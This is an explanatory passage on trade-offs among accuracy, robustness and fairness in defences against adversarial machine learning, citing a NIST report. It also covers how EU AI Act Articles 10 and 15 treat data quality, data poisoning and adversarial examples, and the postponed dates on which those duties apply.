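In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues say that a system optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust and less fair, while one optimised for robustness may be less accurate and also less fair. They recommend comparing defences on several measures and discarding any defence that another beats on at least one measure and matches or beats on the rest. The remaining defences form the Pareto front. All four ear-and-fur classifiers are on it, since none beats another on both clean and robust accuracy, but the average robust CIFAR-10 model is not. Usually no defence on the front is mathematically best, so organisations have to set priorities according to the system and its use.

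According to the NIST report, it "may not be possible" to maximise all these properties together. Vassilev (2025) calls it impossible in slides from the same year, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*. The report's wording fits the evidence better, because Tsipras and colleagues proved a conflict for one kind of data, and other kinds have none.

In the European Union, the AI Act makes some of these choices legal duties, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Under the European Commission's text of Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers' data management must also cover the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps. Datasets can meet the standard in combination, which leaves room for using trusted and scraped sets in different roles.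 However, a dataset that passes an ordinary check for label errors could contain clean-label poison.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's text, robustness covers errors and faults, while cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, so most adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial examples. They must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or tolerable number of poisoned examples, and it leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to later work that the Commission is to encourage. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial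 Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research to help standards writers.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.
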